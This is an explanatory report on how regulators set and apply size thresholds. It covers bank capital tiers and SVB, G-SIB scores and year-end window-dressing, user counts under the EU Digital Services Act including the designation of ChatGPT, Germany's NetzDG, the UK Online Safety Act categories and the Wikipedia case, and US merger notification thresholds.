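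Michelle Bowman, another member of the Fed's board, argued that the unusual business models of the banks that failed in 2023 did not justify stricter rules for a broad range of banks. The old threshold may not have saved SVB anyway. The Fed's severe stress scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates, so a bank badly exposed to rising rates could have passed it. Most of SVB's losses were on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and even banks in the strictest category don't deduct those losses from capital. Supervisors also knew about many of SVB's problems, and had 31 unresolved findings against it when it failed.

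The higher thresholds therefore delayed closer scrutiny of SVB and let it hold fewer liquid assets, but nobody can show that they caused its failure. The case shows more clearly that a rule that waits for a four-quarter average and then phases in the duties can take effect too late for a bank that triples in size in two years. Bowman became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, and the thresholds may soon change again. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that banks hoped the new thresholds would rise with economic growth.

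### A score built from market shares

Regulators use a more detailed measure than assets for the world's largest banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, identifies global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could do damage across borders. These banks must fund themselves with extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses.

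Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, explain how the committee calculates each bank's score. It uses 13 indicators in five categories, each worth 20 percent: size, links to other financial firms, complexity, activity across borders, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. For each indicator, the bank's amount is divided by the total for a sample of about 75 of the largest banks in the world. The resulting market shares are then combined:

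score = 10,000 × the sum of (weight × market share) over all indicators

Suppose a bank has 3 percent of the sample's over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that two parties agree on directly, such as interest-rate swaps. This indicator has a weight of 6.67 percent, so it adds about 20 points to the bank's score.

A bank that scores 130 points or more is a G-SIB and must hold extra capital. From 130 to 229 points, this surcharge is 1 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The surcharge rises in steps, called notches, to 1.5 percent at 230 points, 2 percent at 330, 2.5 percent at 430 and 3.5 percent at 530. If the bank in the example is heading for 232 points, it can cut its derivatives by a fifth and finish at 228. With €500 billion in risk-weighted assets, it then needs €2.5 billion less capital than it would at 232.

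The cut can be temporary, because most of the indicators record only the amount on the last day of the financial year. Since the score is based on market shares, one bank's cut also slightly raises other banks' scores. Retail banks, which hold fewer assets they can quickly sell and buy back, may therefore look more important than they are.

### Smaller on the last day of the year

Banks do less business at the end of the year for many reasons, including holidays, taxes and other rules that use year-end figures. Naylor and colleagues separated the effect of the G-SIB score from these other causes with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change after a new rule. Their quarterly data covered 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. These banks held 97 percent of the world's over-the-counter derivatives by notional value, the face amount used to calculate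 payments.

The study compared 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below one of the steps with 55 that were above a step or far from one. Only the first group could gain much from a small cut in their score. Before the surcharges took effect in 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5 percent at year-end, compared with the quarters before and after. After that, the reduction stayed about the same among the 55 banks, but among the 15 it grew to more than 20 percent in 2019 and was still nearly 15 percent in 2021.

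After adjusting for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues attributed 8 percentage points of the reduction to the G-SIB rules. The 15 banks held derivatives with a notional value of €351 trillion, so this comes to roughly €30 trillion a year, about 5 percent of the world total and about half of the whole year-end fall. The sum is so large because notional values far exceed the money at risk.

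The evidence is weaker for 2020 and 2021, when the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The result for repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds, was larger but much less certain. Window-dressing may also have affected how banks were grouped, because the researchers used banks' usual scores and window-dressing itself pushes a score below a step. This probably matters little, because a 20 percent cut in derivatives typically moves the score by a few points and the band was 40 points wide.

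The printed formula also overstates the fall in activity. It adds the fall from the previous quarter to the rise in the next one, then divides the sum by the average of the quarters before and after. A bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100 has cut its activity by 10 percent, but the formula gives 20. If the calculations used this formula, the true reduction would be nearer €15 trillion. However, the text treats the results as ordinary percentage falls, so the formula may be a misprint. Either way, the G-SIB rules would account for about half of the fall.

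Bassi and colleagues (2023), as described by Naylor and colleagues, studied daily repo trades at six G-SIBs, and their results also support the main conclusion. In the last four days of the year, the three banks that were close to a step cut the repos that counted towards their score but kept up those that did not. The other three banks cut neither kind. Six banks is a very small sample, but a holiday slowdown can't easily explain why only the repos that counted fell.

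Window-dressing has also changed the requirements banks face. Garcia and colleagues (2023), whose results the same paper summarizes, estimated the G-SIB scores EU banks would have received using data from neighboring quarters. Between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements than those scores implied, and three avoided G-SIB status.

In a joint response to the Basel Committee's reform plans, three trade associations for banks and financial markets (GFMA, IIF and ISDA) wrote of "perceived" window-dressing and denied that the proposal rested on robust evidence. Their criticism is fair for the results on repos. It is much less convincing for derivatives, because banks that had more to gain from cutting their derivatives began to make larger cuts when the surcharges were introduced.

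### Averaging over the year

The usual remedy for banks shrinking just before a reporting date is to measure them more often and take the average. Suppose a bank holds €10 trillion in derivatives for most of the year but reduces them to €8 trillion for the last two weeks of December. A year-end measurement would record €8 trillion, while a daily average over the year would be about €9.9 trillion.

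| Measurement | Amount counted (€ trillion) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 only | 8.00 | 20% |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 9.50 | 5% |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 9.83 | 1.7% |
| Average of every day | 9.92 | 0.8% |

If the figure is a daily average, a bank can lower it by 20 percent only by holding a fifth less all year, which means giving up business. Averaging therefore makes it almost useless to shrink briefly around the reporting date.

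Experience with another rule, the leverage ratio, suggests that using daily averages makes banks less likely to shrink temporarily for reporting dates. The ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. EU banks could calculate it from quarter-end positions, while some other countries required daily averages. According to Naylor and colleagues, Aldasoro and colleagues (2022) found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

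Averages of a bank's size cost more to produce than single-date figures, and they lag when a bank grows fast, as SVB did. Requirements also still jump at each threshold, so a bank near one still has a reason to stay below it.

In March 2024, the Basel Committee (2024) proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year. *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"*, a trade-press report by The Full FX, said the committee leaned towards daily averages. The committee's 2025 assessment still used data from the end of the 2024 financial year. On October 16, 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window-dressing and a consultation on the rest of the scoring method. Fewer banks may have to report in future. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculated that a higher threshold of €350 billion would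 shrink the pool of additional reporting banks by 60 percent.

US G-SIBs calculate both the Basel score and a second score that gives weight to short-term wholesale funding, and the higher of the two resulting surcharges applies. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would base both scores on averages. G-SIBs would generally report daily averages for items they can trade quickly, such as derivatives and securities held for trading. They could report monthly averages for items that are harder to adjust or costlier to track, such as assets with no market price.

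The proposal would also narrow the second method's score bands so that each step costs a bank less. Banks would be close to a step more often, but would gain less by dropping below it.

Large banks that are not yet G-SIBs would only have to average four quarter-end values. The Federal Reserve reasoned that these banks have less to gain from managing their figures and are less able to produce daily ones. That is true of most of them, but a bank just below the 130-point threshold has much to gain, and it could still lower its score by cutting back at the end of each quarter.

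By early December 2026, the Fed had not adopted the rule. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, Bowman told Congress on December 1 that the Fed expected to finish shortly, but gave no date. Walker (2026) reported a day later in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six US banks faced higher surcharges under the American rules than under the Basel ones. Until the Fed acts, those surcharges will still depend largely on what the banks hold on December 31.

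## How are a platform's users counted, and who decides the count?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on illegal content and other online risks, places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients (users) in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Firms count their own users, with no rules comparable to the detailed accounting rules banks follow when calculating their assets. Several firms have gone to court over what the count should include and what should depend on it.

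### From a published figure to extra duties

A platform or search engine must publish its user count at least once every six months. If the figure is 45 million or more, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the service as a "very large" online platform or search engine. The Commission may rely on the published figure, ask the firm for more information or use any other data it has. After designation, the firm has four months to comply with the rules for very large services.

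Each figure is an average over six months, so it lags behind fast growth, as the four-quarter average did with Silicon Valley Bank. A service with 35, 38, 42, 47, 52 and 56 million users in six successive months passes 45 million in the fourth month, but its average does not reach 45 million until the end of the sixth.

The General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), a ruling by the lower of the EU's two main courts, lists the extra duties. A designated firm must assess the risks its service creates for society, such as the spread of illegal products or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. It must pay for an independent audit, set up a compliance department, publish a searchable archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. If it recommends content or products, it must offer a version of those recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling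 the user. It also pays the Commission a yearly supervisory fee. These fees totalled €54.8 million in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

All of these duties begin at the same number of users, so the threshold is a notch. Researchers can't easily test for bunching below it because so few services have anywhere near 45 million users. The latest additions, in August 2026, brought the total number of designated services to only 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

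A service leaves the top tier only after its count has stayed below 45 million for a full year. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site, on May 27, 2025, but Stripchat has gone to court over its supervisory fee for that year.

### Who is an active recipient?

The DSA counts anyone who asks a platform to host information and anyone who is exposed to information it hosts, so a person who posts a video and a person who watches it are both recipients. Garot, in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, explains how the General Court applied this definition in 2025. A platform can't exclude people for having no account, buying nothing, refusing cookies or using the app instead of the website. It may exclude accidental visitors who never saw the hosted content. The minimum length for a visit to count depends on the service, and the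 court accepted a range of 3 to 45 seconds.

Platforms must also avoid counting the same person twice, and should leave out bots where possible. According to X's *AMARS in the EU*, the social network includes people who read posts without logging in, counts a person with several accounts or devices only once, and excludes bots and scrapers.

Counting each person once is hard because the DSA doesn't let platforms track or profile people for this purpose. Someone who visits a site on a phone and a laptop without logging in looks like two visitors. Suppose a shop records visits from 54 million devices a month. If it assumes that the average visitor uses 1.2 devices, it will count 45 million recipients and the Commission will designate it, but if it assumes 1.3, it will count 41.5 million and avoid designation. Some services are close enough to the threshold for such assumptions to matter. The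 gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users before its designation in August 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

### Zalando: 83 million or 30 million?

Zalando, a Berlin online fashion shop, was the first firm to challenge its designation. It sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer products on its site through a "Partner Programme". Only the partner business counts as an online platform under the DSA, because a shop that displays its own products isn't hosting anyone else's information.

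In April 2023 the Commission designated Zalando based on a count of everyone who used its site, more than 83 million people. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them had been exposed to partners' offers, an estimate based on the value of the partners' sales. The General Court rejected the estimate in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025).

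The trouble with Zalando's estimate is that sales measure what people buy, while the DSA counts what they see. Zalando's own retail business makes up 61 percent of the total, according to Kroet, in *Online retailer Zalando bound by strictest EU platform rules*, which leaves 39 percent for partners. Suppose, as a simplification, that each product page a visitor opens has a 39 percent chance of showing a partner's offer. The share of visitors who see at least one such offer after n pages is

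1 − 0.61ⁿ

If every visitor opened one page, 32 million people would see a partner's offer, close to Zalando's figure. With two pages the number would be 52 million, which is above the threshold, and with five it would be 76 million. Real shoppers don't choose pages at random, and some may look only at brands that Zalando sells itself. But with almost any realistic amount of browsing, the share of visitors who see a partner's offer would be much larger than the partners' share of sales.

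The design of Zalando's site made it difficult to count exposure directly. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, they shared a single page with the same text and pictures, and customers found out who the seller was only after choosing a size or other details. Zalando couldn't separate the people who had seen partners' information from those who hadn't, so the court allowed the Commission to treat all 83 million as exposed. Zalando could still have used a lower number if it had found a reliable way to calculate it.

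The ruling therefore leaves it to the firm to separate its users, and any doubt counts against the firm if it can't. This makes practical sense because Zalando designs the pages and holds the browsing data, while the Commission does neither. If doubts counted in the firm's favor, a platform could also stay below 45 million users by mixing its own offers with other sellers' so thoroughly that nobody could tell them apart.

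Zalando argues that this is contradictory, because if customers can't tell the two kinds of content apart, all of it should count as Zalando's own and the DSA shouldn't apply. The company says it produces or checks everything before it goes online. The General Court replied that Zalando's checks and edits don't change where the information comes from, which is at least partly the outside sellers. That answers who supplied the content, but not how many people saw it. In its appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's higher court, Zalando argues that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

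### Why a count may be too high but not too low

Zalando also objected that the DSA lets each firm choose its own method of counting users. Some platforms, it said, reported all visitors, while others reported only customers who had logged in. Two equally large services could publish very different numbers, and the Commission might designate only the one with the higher number. Zalando argued that the law was therefore too vague and treated firms unequally.

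The General Court accepted that the broad definition might lead some platforms to overestimate their users. It didn't consider this a problem for designation, which depends only on whether a service reaches 45 million users. But underestimates would defeat the purpose of the law, because a service that reaches a large part of the population could escape the extra duties.

This reasoning works well for a service with 150 million users that reports 170 million, but less well near the threshold, where a platform with 43 million users that reports 47 million takes on every extra duty by mistake. The court in effect preferred a law that covers too many platforms to one that covers too few, which makes sense if a missed risk does more harm than an unnecessary audit.

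On unequal treatment, the court answered that a firm which undercounts its users is breaking the law, and that this doesn't make the law itself defective. According to *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a note on the case by the law firm A&L Goodbody, the court left each provider responsible for choosing a reliable method that doesn't underestimate. That answer is fair in law, but it does little to help a firm whose rivals undercount unless the Commission checks their figures. The Commission can check them, since it can use outside data to designate a service.

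### Amazon and the case against a single number

Amazon accepted that its store had more than 45 million recipients, but argued that marketplaces don't cause the kinds of risk the DSA is meant to address. It also argued that lawmakers should have looked at more than a number, for example by using qualitative criteria or a rebuttable presumption like the one in the Digital Markets Act, a related EU law.

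The General Court ruled against Amazon in November 2025. It agreed that the extra duties interfere with a firm's freedom to conduct business, but found that consumer protection justified the interference. A marketplace that reaches 45 million people can expose a significant part of the EU's population to dangerous or illegal products, even if it has checked its sellers well so far.

The court relied on the Commission's reasons for choosing a number over qualitative criteria when it drafted the law. The Commission had expected case-by-case decisions to take longer, cost more and leave firms less certain of their position. Kaplow's argument for rules over standards also supports using a number, but it is strongest when thousands of firms face the same question. Amazon argued similarly that the law affects so few platforms that examining each more closely would not be an excessive burden. The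 court answered that the extra work would still delay the duties and use up resources the Commission needs for supervision.

The ruling establishes that the threshold is lawful, not that it is the best test. EU lawmakers have wide discretion over economic and social choices of this kind, so the court would have struck the threshold down only if it were "manifestly inappropriate". Amazon has appealed, according to Tar's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (2026). The Commission won but has appealed too, arguing that the judges shouldn't have let Amazon challenge these provisions, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

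### When the exact number matters

The Commission also uses the count to divide the supervisory fee among designated services, so a service that overestimates its users pays more. Suppose two services each have 50 million users and split a fee of €2 million in proportion to their counts. If one of them counts devices and reports 75 million, it pays €1.2 million instead of €1 million, and the other pays €800,000. The real formula is more complicated, but each service's fee still depends on its count relative to the others.

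For the 2023 fees, the Commission decided that the firms' own figures were too inconsistent to compare. It took data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to all the services. It attached a description of the method to each fee decision. TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, challenged their fees.

In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted both the common method and the outside data, but annulled the fee decision because the Commission had attached the method to individual decisions instead of adopting a delegated act, as the DSA requires. A delegated act is a set of detailed rules that the Commission writes under powers granted by a law. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before adopting one, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit,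 can object before it takes effect. The Commission had avoided this scrutiny. The court annulled Meta's fee decisions on the same ground.

TikTok and Meta did not get their money back straight away. The court found no error in the duty to pay, so it kept the decisions in force until the Commission replaces them. The Commission has up to 12 months to do this after the judgments become final, and it has postponed that deadline by appealing both rulings. The Commission counted 11 court cases over fees at the end of March 2026, including these two appeals. Google, Amazon and Zalando had brought some of the others.

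The TikTok ruling required a delegated act only for the fees, but it also affects designation, because the court said that the number of active recipients must mean the same thing throughout the DSA. The law says only that the Commission "may" adopt a delegated act on counting users for designation. Garot argues that the court has in effect made this an obligation. The Zalando ruling suggests otherwise, since it upheld a designation made without any common method. Even so, once the Commission has an official method for fees, it will be hard to justify using a different one to decide which platforms cross the threshold of 45 million users.

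By February 2026 the Commission had made the counting method a lower priority, according to Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*. Until the Commission or the Court of Justice acts, firms have to choose their own methods and defend them afterwards.

### ChatGPT and the problem of counting one function

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, based on a figure of 159.1 million average monthly recipients published by its developer, OpenAI. This figure covers only ChatGPT search, the function that looks things up on the web.

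OpenAI reported 11.2 million recipients for ChatGPT search in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The next figure, for the six months to September 2025, was 120.4 million, so ChatGPT search went from just below the threshold to far above it between one publication and the next.

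Even then, the designation took another 11 months. Besides considering the number of users, the Commission had to decide whether a chatbot could be a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service for searching, in principle, all websites. A Commission spokesman said that language models needed case-by-case analysis, GDN Online reported. A numerical threshold saves time only once everyone agrees on what kind of service it applies to. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, more than a year after its count first exceeded 45 million.

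Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million people are only part of ChatGPT's audience. Many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to separate its functions in the decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging.

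It is therefore unclear how far OpenAI's new duties extend. The DSA requires a designated firm to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one of these. If so, a count of search users would bring much of the rest of the product under the same duties. If not, OpenAI would have to assess the risk that a search result misleads a voter, but perhaps not the risk that an answer given without a search does.

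Zalando couldn't separate the users of its two businesses, so the Commission counted them all. OpenAI publishes a separate figure for search, but that figure could fall if ChatGPT answered more questions without searching the web, even if just as many people used it. This makes no difference to whether ChatGPT crosses the threshold, since OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million recipients for the six months to September 2026. For a chatbot with about 45 million search users, a change in how often it searches could decide whether it is designated.

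## What happens when small services are dangerous and large ones are not?

A regulator can count a platform's users correctly and still place its strictest duties on the wrong services. A forum with a few thousand members can encourage suicide, while an encyclopedia read by more than a third of a country may do almost no harm. Germany and the UK both based online content laws partly on user numbers, and both had trouble with services whose danger didn't match their size.

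### Germany's two million registered users

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had to remove "clearly illegal" posts within 24 hours and other illegal posts within seven days, according to *Germany's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025), a summary by the American think tank ITIF. Systematic failures could cost a network up to €50 million.

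Networks also had to publish regular reports on complaints. Germany's draft law, as sent to the European Commission, put the cost of each report at about €50,000. That is 2.5 cents per user for a network with two million users, but €5 per user for one with 10,000. This fixed cost gave lawmakers a good reason to exempt small networks.

The number of registered users can be a poor measure of how many people a service reaches. A network with 2.5 million accounts, half of them abandoned, would be above the threshold. A video site with ten million viewers but only one million accounts would fall below it, despite reaching far more people. It can also be hard to tell which accounts belong to people in Germany. The EU's DSA later counted active users instead.

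NetzDG also left out some services regardless of size. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, it covered only profit-making platforms on which users could share any kind of content. It did not cover private messaging services or platforms for specific content.

Telegram was hard to classify because it was a messaging app with large public channels. Its dispute with German regulators was about what kind of service it was, which a count of its users couldn't settle. A research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, examined how to distinguish "semi-public" group chats with several thousand members from private conversations. In October 2022 the Federal Office of Justice treated Telegram as a social network and fined it €5.125 million. Telegram had no proper tool for reporting illegal content and no legal entity in Germany to receive official letters,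 according to Counter Extremism Project's *Germany Fines Telegram For Failing To Comply With Online Content Moderation Law*. The office upheld the fines in April 2023, Digital Policy Alert reports.

The EU's DSA has since replaced most of NetzDG. It has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, and Germany repealed the replaced parts of NetzDG that May. A network with three million German users now has the same basic duty to act on reports of illegal content as a much smaller one, and the strictest duties begin only at 45 million users across the EU.

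### Britain's three categories

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 also imposes basic duties on services of every size. Search engines and services that show people one another's content must deal with illegal material and, if children are likely to use them, protect children from harmful material. The Act adds duties for three categories of service, and ministers set the thresholds for those categories in February 2025. The communications regulator, Ofcom, published the first list of services in each category on July 10, 2026, in its *Register of categorised services*.

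| Category | Threshold (average monthly UK users) | Main extra duties | Services on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million and a recommender system; or more than 7 million, a recommender system and a way to forward or share posts within the service | Tools to filter content and unverified users; optional identity checks; protection for journalism and political content; keeping to its own terms of service; action against fraudulent advertising | 11, including Facebook, TikTok and Reddit |
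| 2A | A search engine with more than 7 million, unless it is a specialist one | Action against fraudulent advertising; fuller records of risk assessments | 4, including Google Search and ChatGPT Search |
| 2B | More than 3 million and private direct messages | Transparency reports and access to information about a deceased child's use, which all three categories must provide | 24, including Pornhub, Discord and Mumsnet |

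A recommender system is an algorithm that affects how people come across other users' content. Some extra duties began when Ofcom published the register, but many of the most important depend on codes of practice that Ofcom has promised by mid-2027, according to Slaughter and May.

ChatGPT Search is in Category 2A because it searches the web. Ofcom notes in the register that OpenAI's extra duties cover the search engine and its results, and that it has made no finding about the rest of the chatbot. Ofcom's note is clearer than the EU's designation, which left it uncertain whether the chat function was covered.

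The user numbers themselves have little science behind them. In Ofcom's *Categorisation* (2024), its advice to ministers, the regulator reported that no research identified a number of users at which content starts to spread markedly faster. It proposed 34 million and 7 million because they are about half and a tenth of the UK population. Dawes (2024), a letter from Ofcom's chief executive, shows how many services would meet the second Category 1 test at other levels:

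| User threshold | Estimated services |
|---|---|
| 7, 6 or 5 million | 16 |
| 4 million | 18 |
| 3 million | 22 |
| 2 million | 25 |

Cutting the threshold from 7 million users to 2 million would have added only nine services, and a forum with a few thousand members would still have been far below it. To reach small services, ministers would have needed a criterion that did not depend on the number of users.

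### The dispute over small but risky services

Parliament had made such a trigger possible. The original bill required thresholds to combine a service's number of users with its functionalities, meaning what users can do on it, such as livestreaming. In July 2023 Baroness Morgan persuaded the House of Lords to change one "and" to "or", so that ministers could base a threshold on either. The government accepted the change that September.

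Ofcom advised against using this option. The Act requires ministers to take into account how "easily, quickly and widely" content spreads, and Ofcom reasoned that content spreads less on a small service than on a large one with the same features. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the small service is safer. An earlier version of the bill had based Category 1 on the risk of harm to adults, but the government replaced that test with one based on spread. Morgan's amendment made it possible to include small, dangerous services in a category whose purpose now suited large ones.

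Michelle Donelan, the Conservative minister who received the advice, initially complained that Category 1 would probably include Amazon but not Pornhub, and would miss small, risky services, according to *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a High Court ruling on the thresholds. She eventually agreed to follow the advice, and so did her Labour successor, Peter Kyle.

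Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025) includes a transcript of the Lords' debate on the regulations on February 24, 2025. Lord Clement-Jones objected that 4chan, 8chan and Telegram would escape the strictest duties because of their size. Lord Russell described a 19-year-old who had just been jailed for crimes including encouraging suicide, and who belonged to an extremist group that had used Telegram. He argued that how widely such a group's material spreads is irrelevant, because it does its damage among a handful of committed followers. Morgan pointed out that the Act requires ministers to consider spread but does not require them to ignore everything else.

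The Lords then voted 86 to 55 for a motion regretting that the regulations left out small, high-risk platforms (UK Parliament, *Online Safety Act 2023*, 2025). A regret motion is only a formal protest, and the regulations took effect three days later.

Baroness Jones, the minister, replied that no service would escape the law by being small. The basic duties apply to perhaps 100,000 services of all sizes, and Ofcom had set up a task force for small but risky ones. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to limit access to a site. She added that the government had looked for a trigger that didn't depend on the number of users, but had found none that worked and feared bringing in hundreds of small, harmless services.

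Jones also argued that the extra duties would do little good on the worst sites. Category 1 services must follow their own terms of service, but a forum that exists to promote suicide has no term against promoting it. Category 1 services must also offer filters, but people who go to such a forum for its content won't turn them on.

This is persuasive for forums devoted to harmful content, but less so for a service like Telegram, where many users would rather avoid such material. It also leaves a gap for adults, because the basic duties protect only children from content that is harmful but legal, while Category 1 services must give adults tools to avoid it. In the Commons debate (Hansard, *Draft Online Safety Act 2023*, 2025), one MP made a different case for including small services. She said that many parents and teachers have never heard of 4chan, and that seeing it on an official list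 would prompt them to talk to children about it. But Ofcom could achieve that by publishing a warning, without imposing every Category 1 duty.

The government's reply also depends on whether Ofcom can enforce the basic duties, and the early results are mixed. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, mostly for having no age checks, and announced that the site had introduced them. But according to a political blog quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), Ofcom's chief executive told MPs in October that firms had paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Act since March 2025. Four of the sites that hadn't paid had blocked British visitors, and three were still running unchanged. Putting such sites in Category 1 would probably not have changed this, because a site that ignores a fine for breaking the basic duties can also ignore one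 for breaking the extra duties.

### Wikipedia and the opposite error

About 26 million people in the UK read Wikipedia each month, far more than the 7 million threshold in the second Category 1 test. NetzDG would not have covered Wikipedia because a charity, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs it, but the British regulations make no exception for charities.

There is little evidence that Wikipedia is dangerous. The Wikimedia Foundation received 664 requests to take down material from all its projects in 2024 and had to comply with four. In the same period, TikTok received 375,899 reports of illegal content and removed 63,723 items. Most Wikipedia readers see only the articles they look for, so content can't easily go viral.

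Wikipedia could still qualify because the regulations define a recommender system so broadly. Its volunteer moderators use a tool called the New Pages Feed, which sorts new articles and predicts their quality to help find poor ones. The tool is meant to stop bad articles from spreading, and most readers never see it, but it is an algorithm that arguably affects how people come across content.

In Category 1, Wikipedia would have to let readers filter out contributions from people who haven't verified their identity. Many articles would make no sense without those contributions. The article on Queen Elizabeth II, for example, has had more than 18,000 edits, and 11 people contributed to its first sentence. To avoid this problem, Johnson, the judge in the case, suggested that readers who chose the filter could see only the pages on which every contributor was verified.

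The Foundation told the court that it might instead limit the number of British visitors. To stay within the threshold of 7 million a month, it would have to turn away 19 million, and most of the harm would fall on readers. The alternative was to remove features such as the moderators' tools, which could have made Wikipedia less safe.

In August 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation and a volunteer Wikipedia editor lost a High Court challenge to the Category 1 thresholds. Mr Justice Johnson accepted that the test might include services with no real risk of viral spread and miss others that had that risk. But he held that a minister may choose a broad rule over a finely tuned one, and that nobody had worked out a better alternative. Officials had considered excluding charities, services without paid advertising, and recommender systems that weren't "integral" to a service, but feared creating loopholes.

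The Foundation also argued that ministers should have considered how long people spend on a service. Wikipedia's readers each spend about 18 minutes a month on it, or 7.8 million hours in total. A service with only 7 million users would reach the same total if each spent 67 minutes a month. Johnson was not convinced, because he saw no clear evidence that time spent predicts viral spread or that regulators could easily measure it.

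Like Amazon in its case against the DSA, the Foundation argued that a fixed rule wasn't needed for so few services. Johnson accepted that it was unusual to use one when fewer than 20 services were likely to be in Category 1. But Johnson wrote that Parliament could have let Ofcom judge each service individually and had chosen general conditions, so Ofcom had to register any service that met them.

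Johnson refused to rule on whether Category 1 duties would violate Wikipedia's freedom of expression, because Ofcom hadn't yet decided whether they applied. He warned that his judgment gave no "green light" to rules that would seriously impede Wikipedia. If the duties made it impossible for Wikipedia to operate, ministers might have to change the thresholds or exempt services of its kind.

### A watch list below the threshold

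When Ofcom published the register, Wikipedia was not in Category 1. The Foundation's lawyer attributes this to a "novel reading of the law" by Ofcom (Bradley-Schmieg (2026), in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*). Ofcom did not publish its reasons with the register. But since Wikipedia has far more than 7 million users, Ofcom must have decided that it lacks either a recommender system or a sharing function as the regulations define them. Johnson had mentioned that disregarding tools only moderators can use was one way to reach that result.

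Ofcom did put Wikipedia on its list of "emerging" Category 1 services, along with iMessage, Messenger and Threads. The Act sets two conditions for this list. A service must have at least 75 percent of the users in one of the Category 1 tests, and it must meet a condition about its functions. In practice, Ofcom applies them as two alternatives:

- at least 25.5 million monthly UK users, with no particular features; or
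- at least 5.25 million, a recommender system and a way to share posts within the service.

The functional condition therefore matters only in the second case. Threads is listed under that test, and the other three are listed only because of their size.

Being on the list brings no extra duties. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's impact assessment, *Online Safety Act (2023) Categorisation Thresholds* (2024), describes it as advance notice for firms that may soon have to comply. Ofcom can also use the list to see which services to check most often. It has already examined their user numbers and features, so it should be able to act faster if they cross the threshold. The list is also public, so anyone can question why a service has stayed just below 7 million users for years.

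The list gives less warning when a service grows faster. A service that grows by 5 percent a month takes about six months to go from 5.25 million to 7 million users, but one that grows by 20 percent a month takes less than two. Ofcom normally averages user numbers over at least six months (Ofcom's *FAQs*, 2026), so the count lags behind fast growth, as it does under the DSA. There is no such list for search engines, so ChatGPT Search's rapid growth could not have triggered this kind of warning.

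Wikipedia would need about 8 million more British readers and a recommender system to enter Category 1 under the 34 million test. The greater uncertainty is the 7 million test, which it could meet without gaining readers if it added a feature that met the definition or if Ofcom changed its reading of the law. Bradley-Schmieg calls that possibility an "existential threat", and the Foundation is still asking for a permanent exemption.

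## How can regulators reach mergers that fall below the notification threshold?

Ofcom can watch a platform approach its threshold for months, but a merger happens once, and the two firms are hard to separate after it closes. Many countries therefore require firms to notify the competition authority of any planned deal above a set size and wait before closing it. Smaller deals can close without the authority hearing of them, but they can still be unlawful. In the US, the authorities may challenge a merger of any size, whether or not the firms had to report it.

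### The American threshold and its yearly rise

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 created the US system of premerger notification. Firms that report a deal must normally wait 30 days before closing it, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *New Federal Premerger Filing Thresholds Set* (2026). Since February 17, 2026, firms have not had to report a deal worth $133.9 million or less. They must report any deal above $535.5 million unless a special exemption applies. They must report a deal between those amounts only if one party has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other has at least $26.8 million, according to Mondaq's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds, Fees Announced*.

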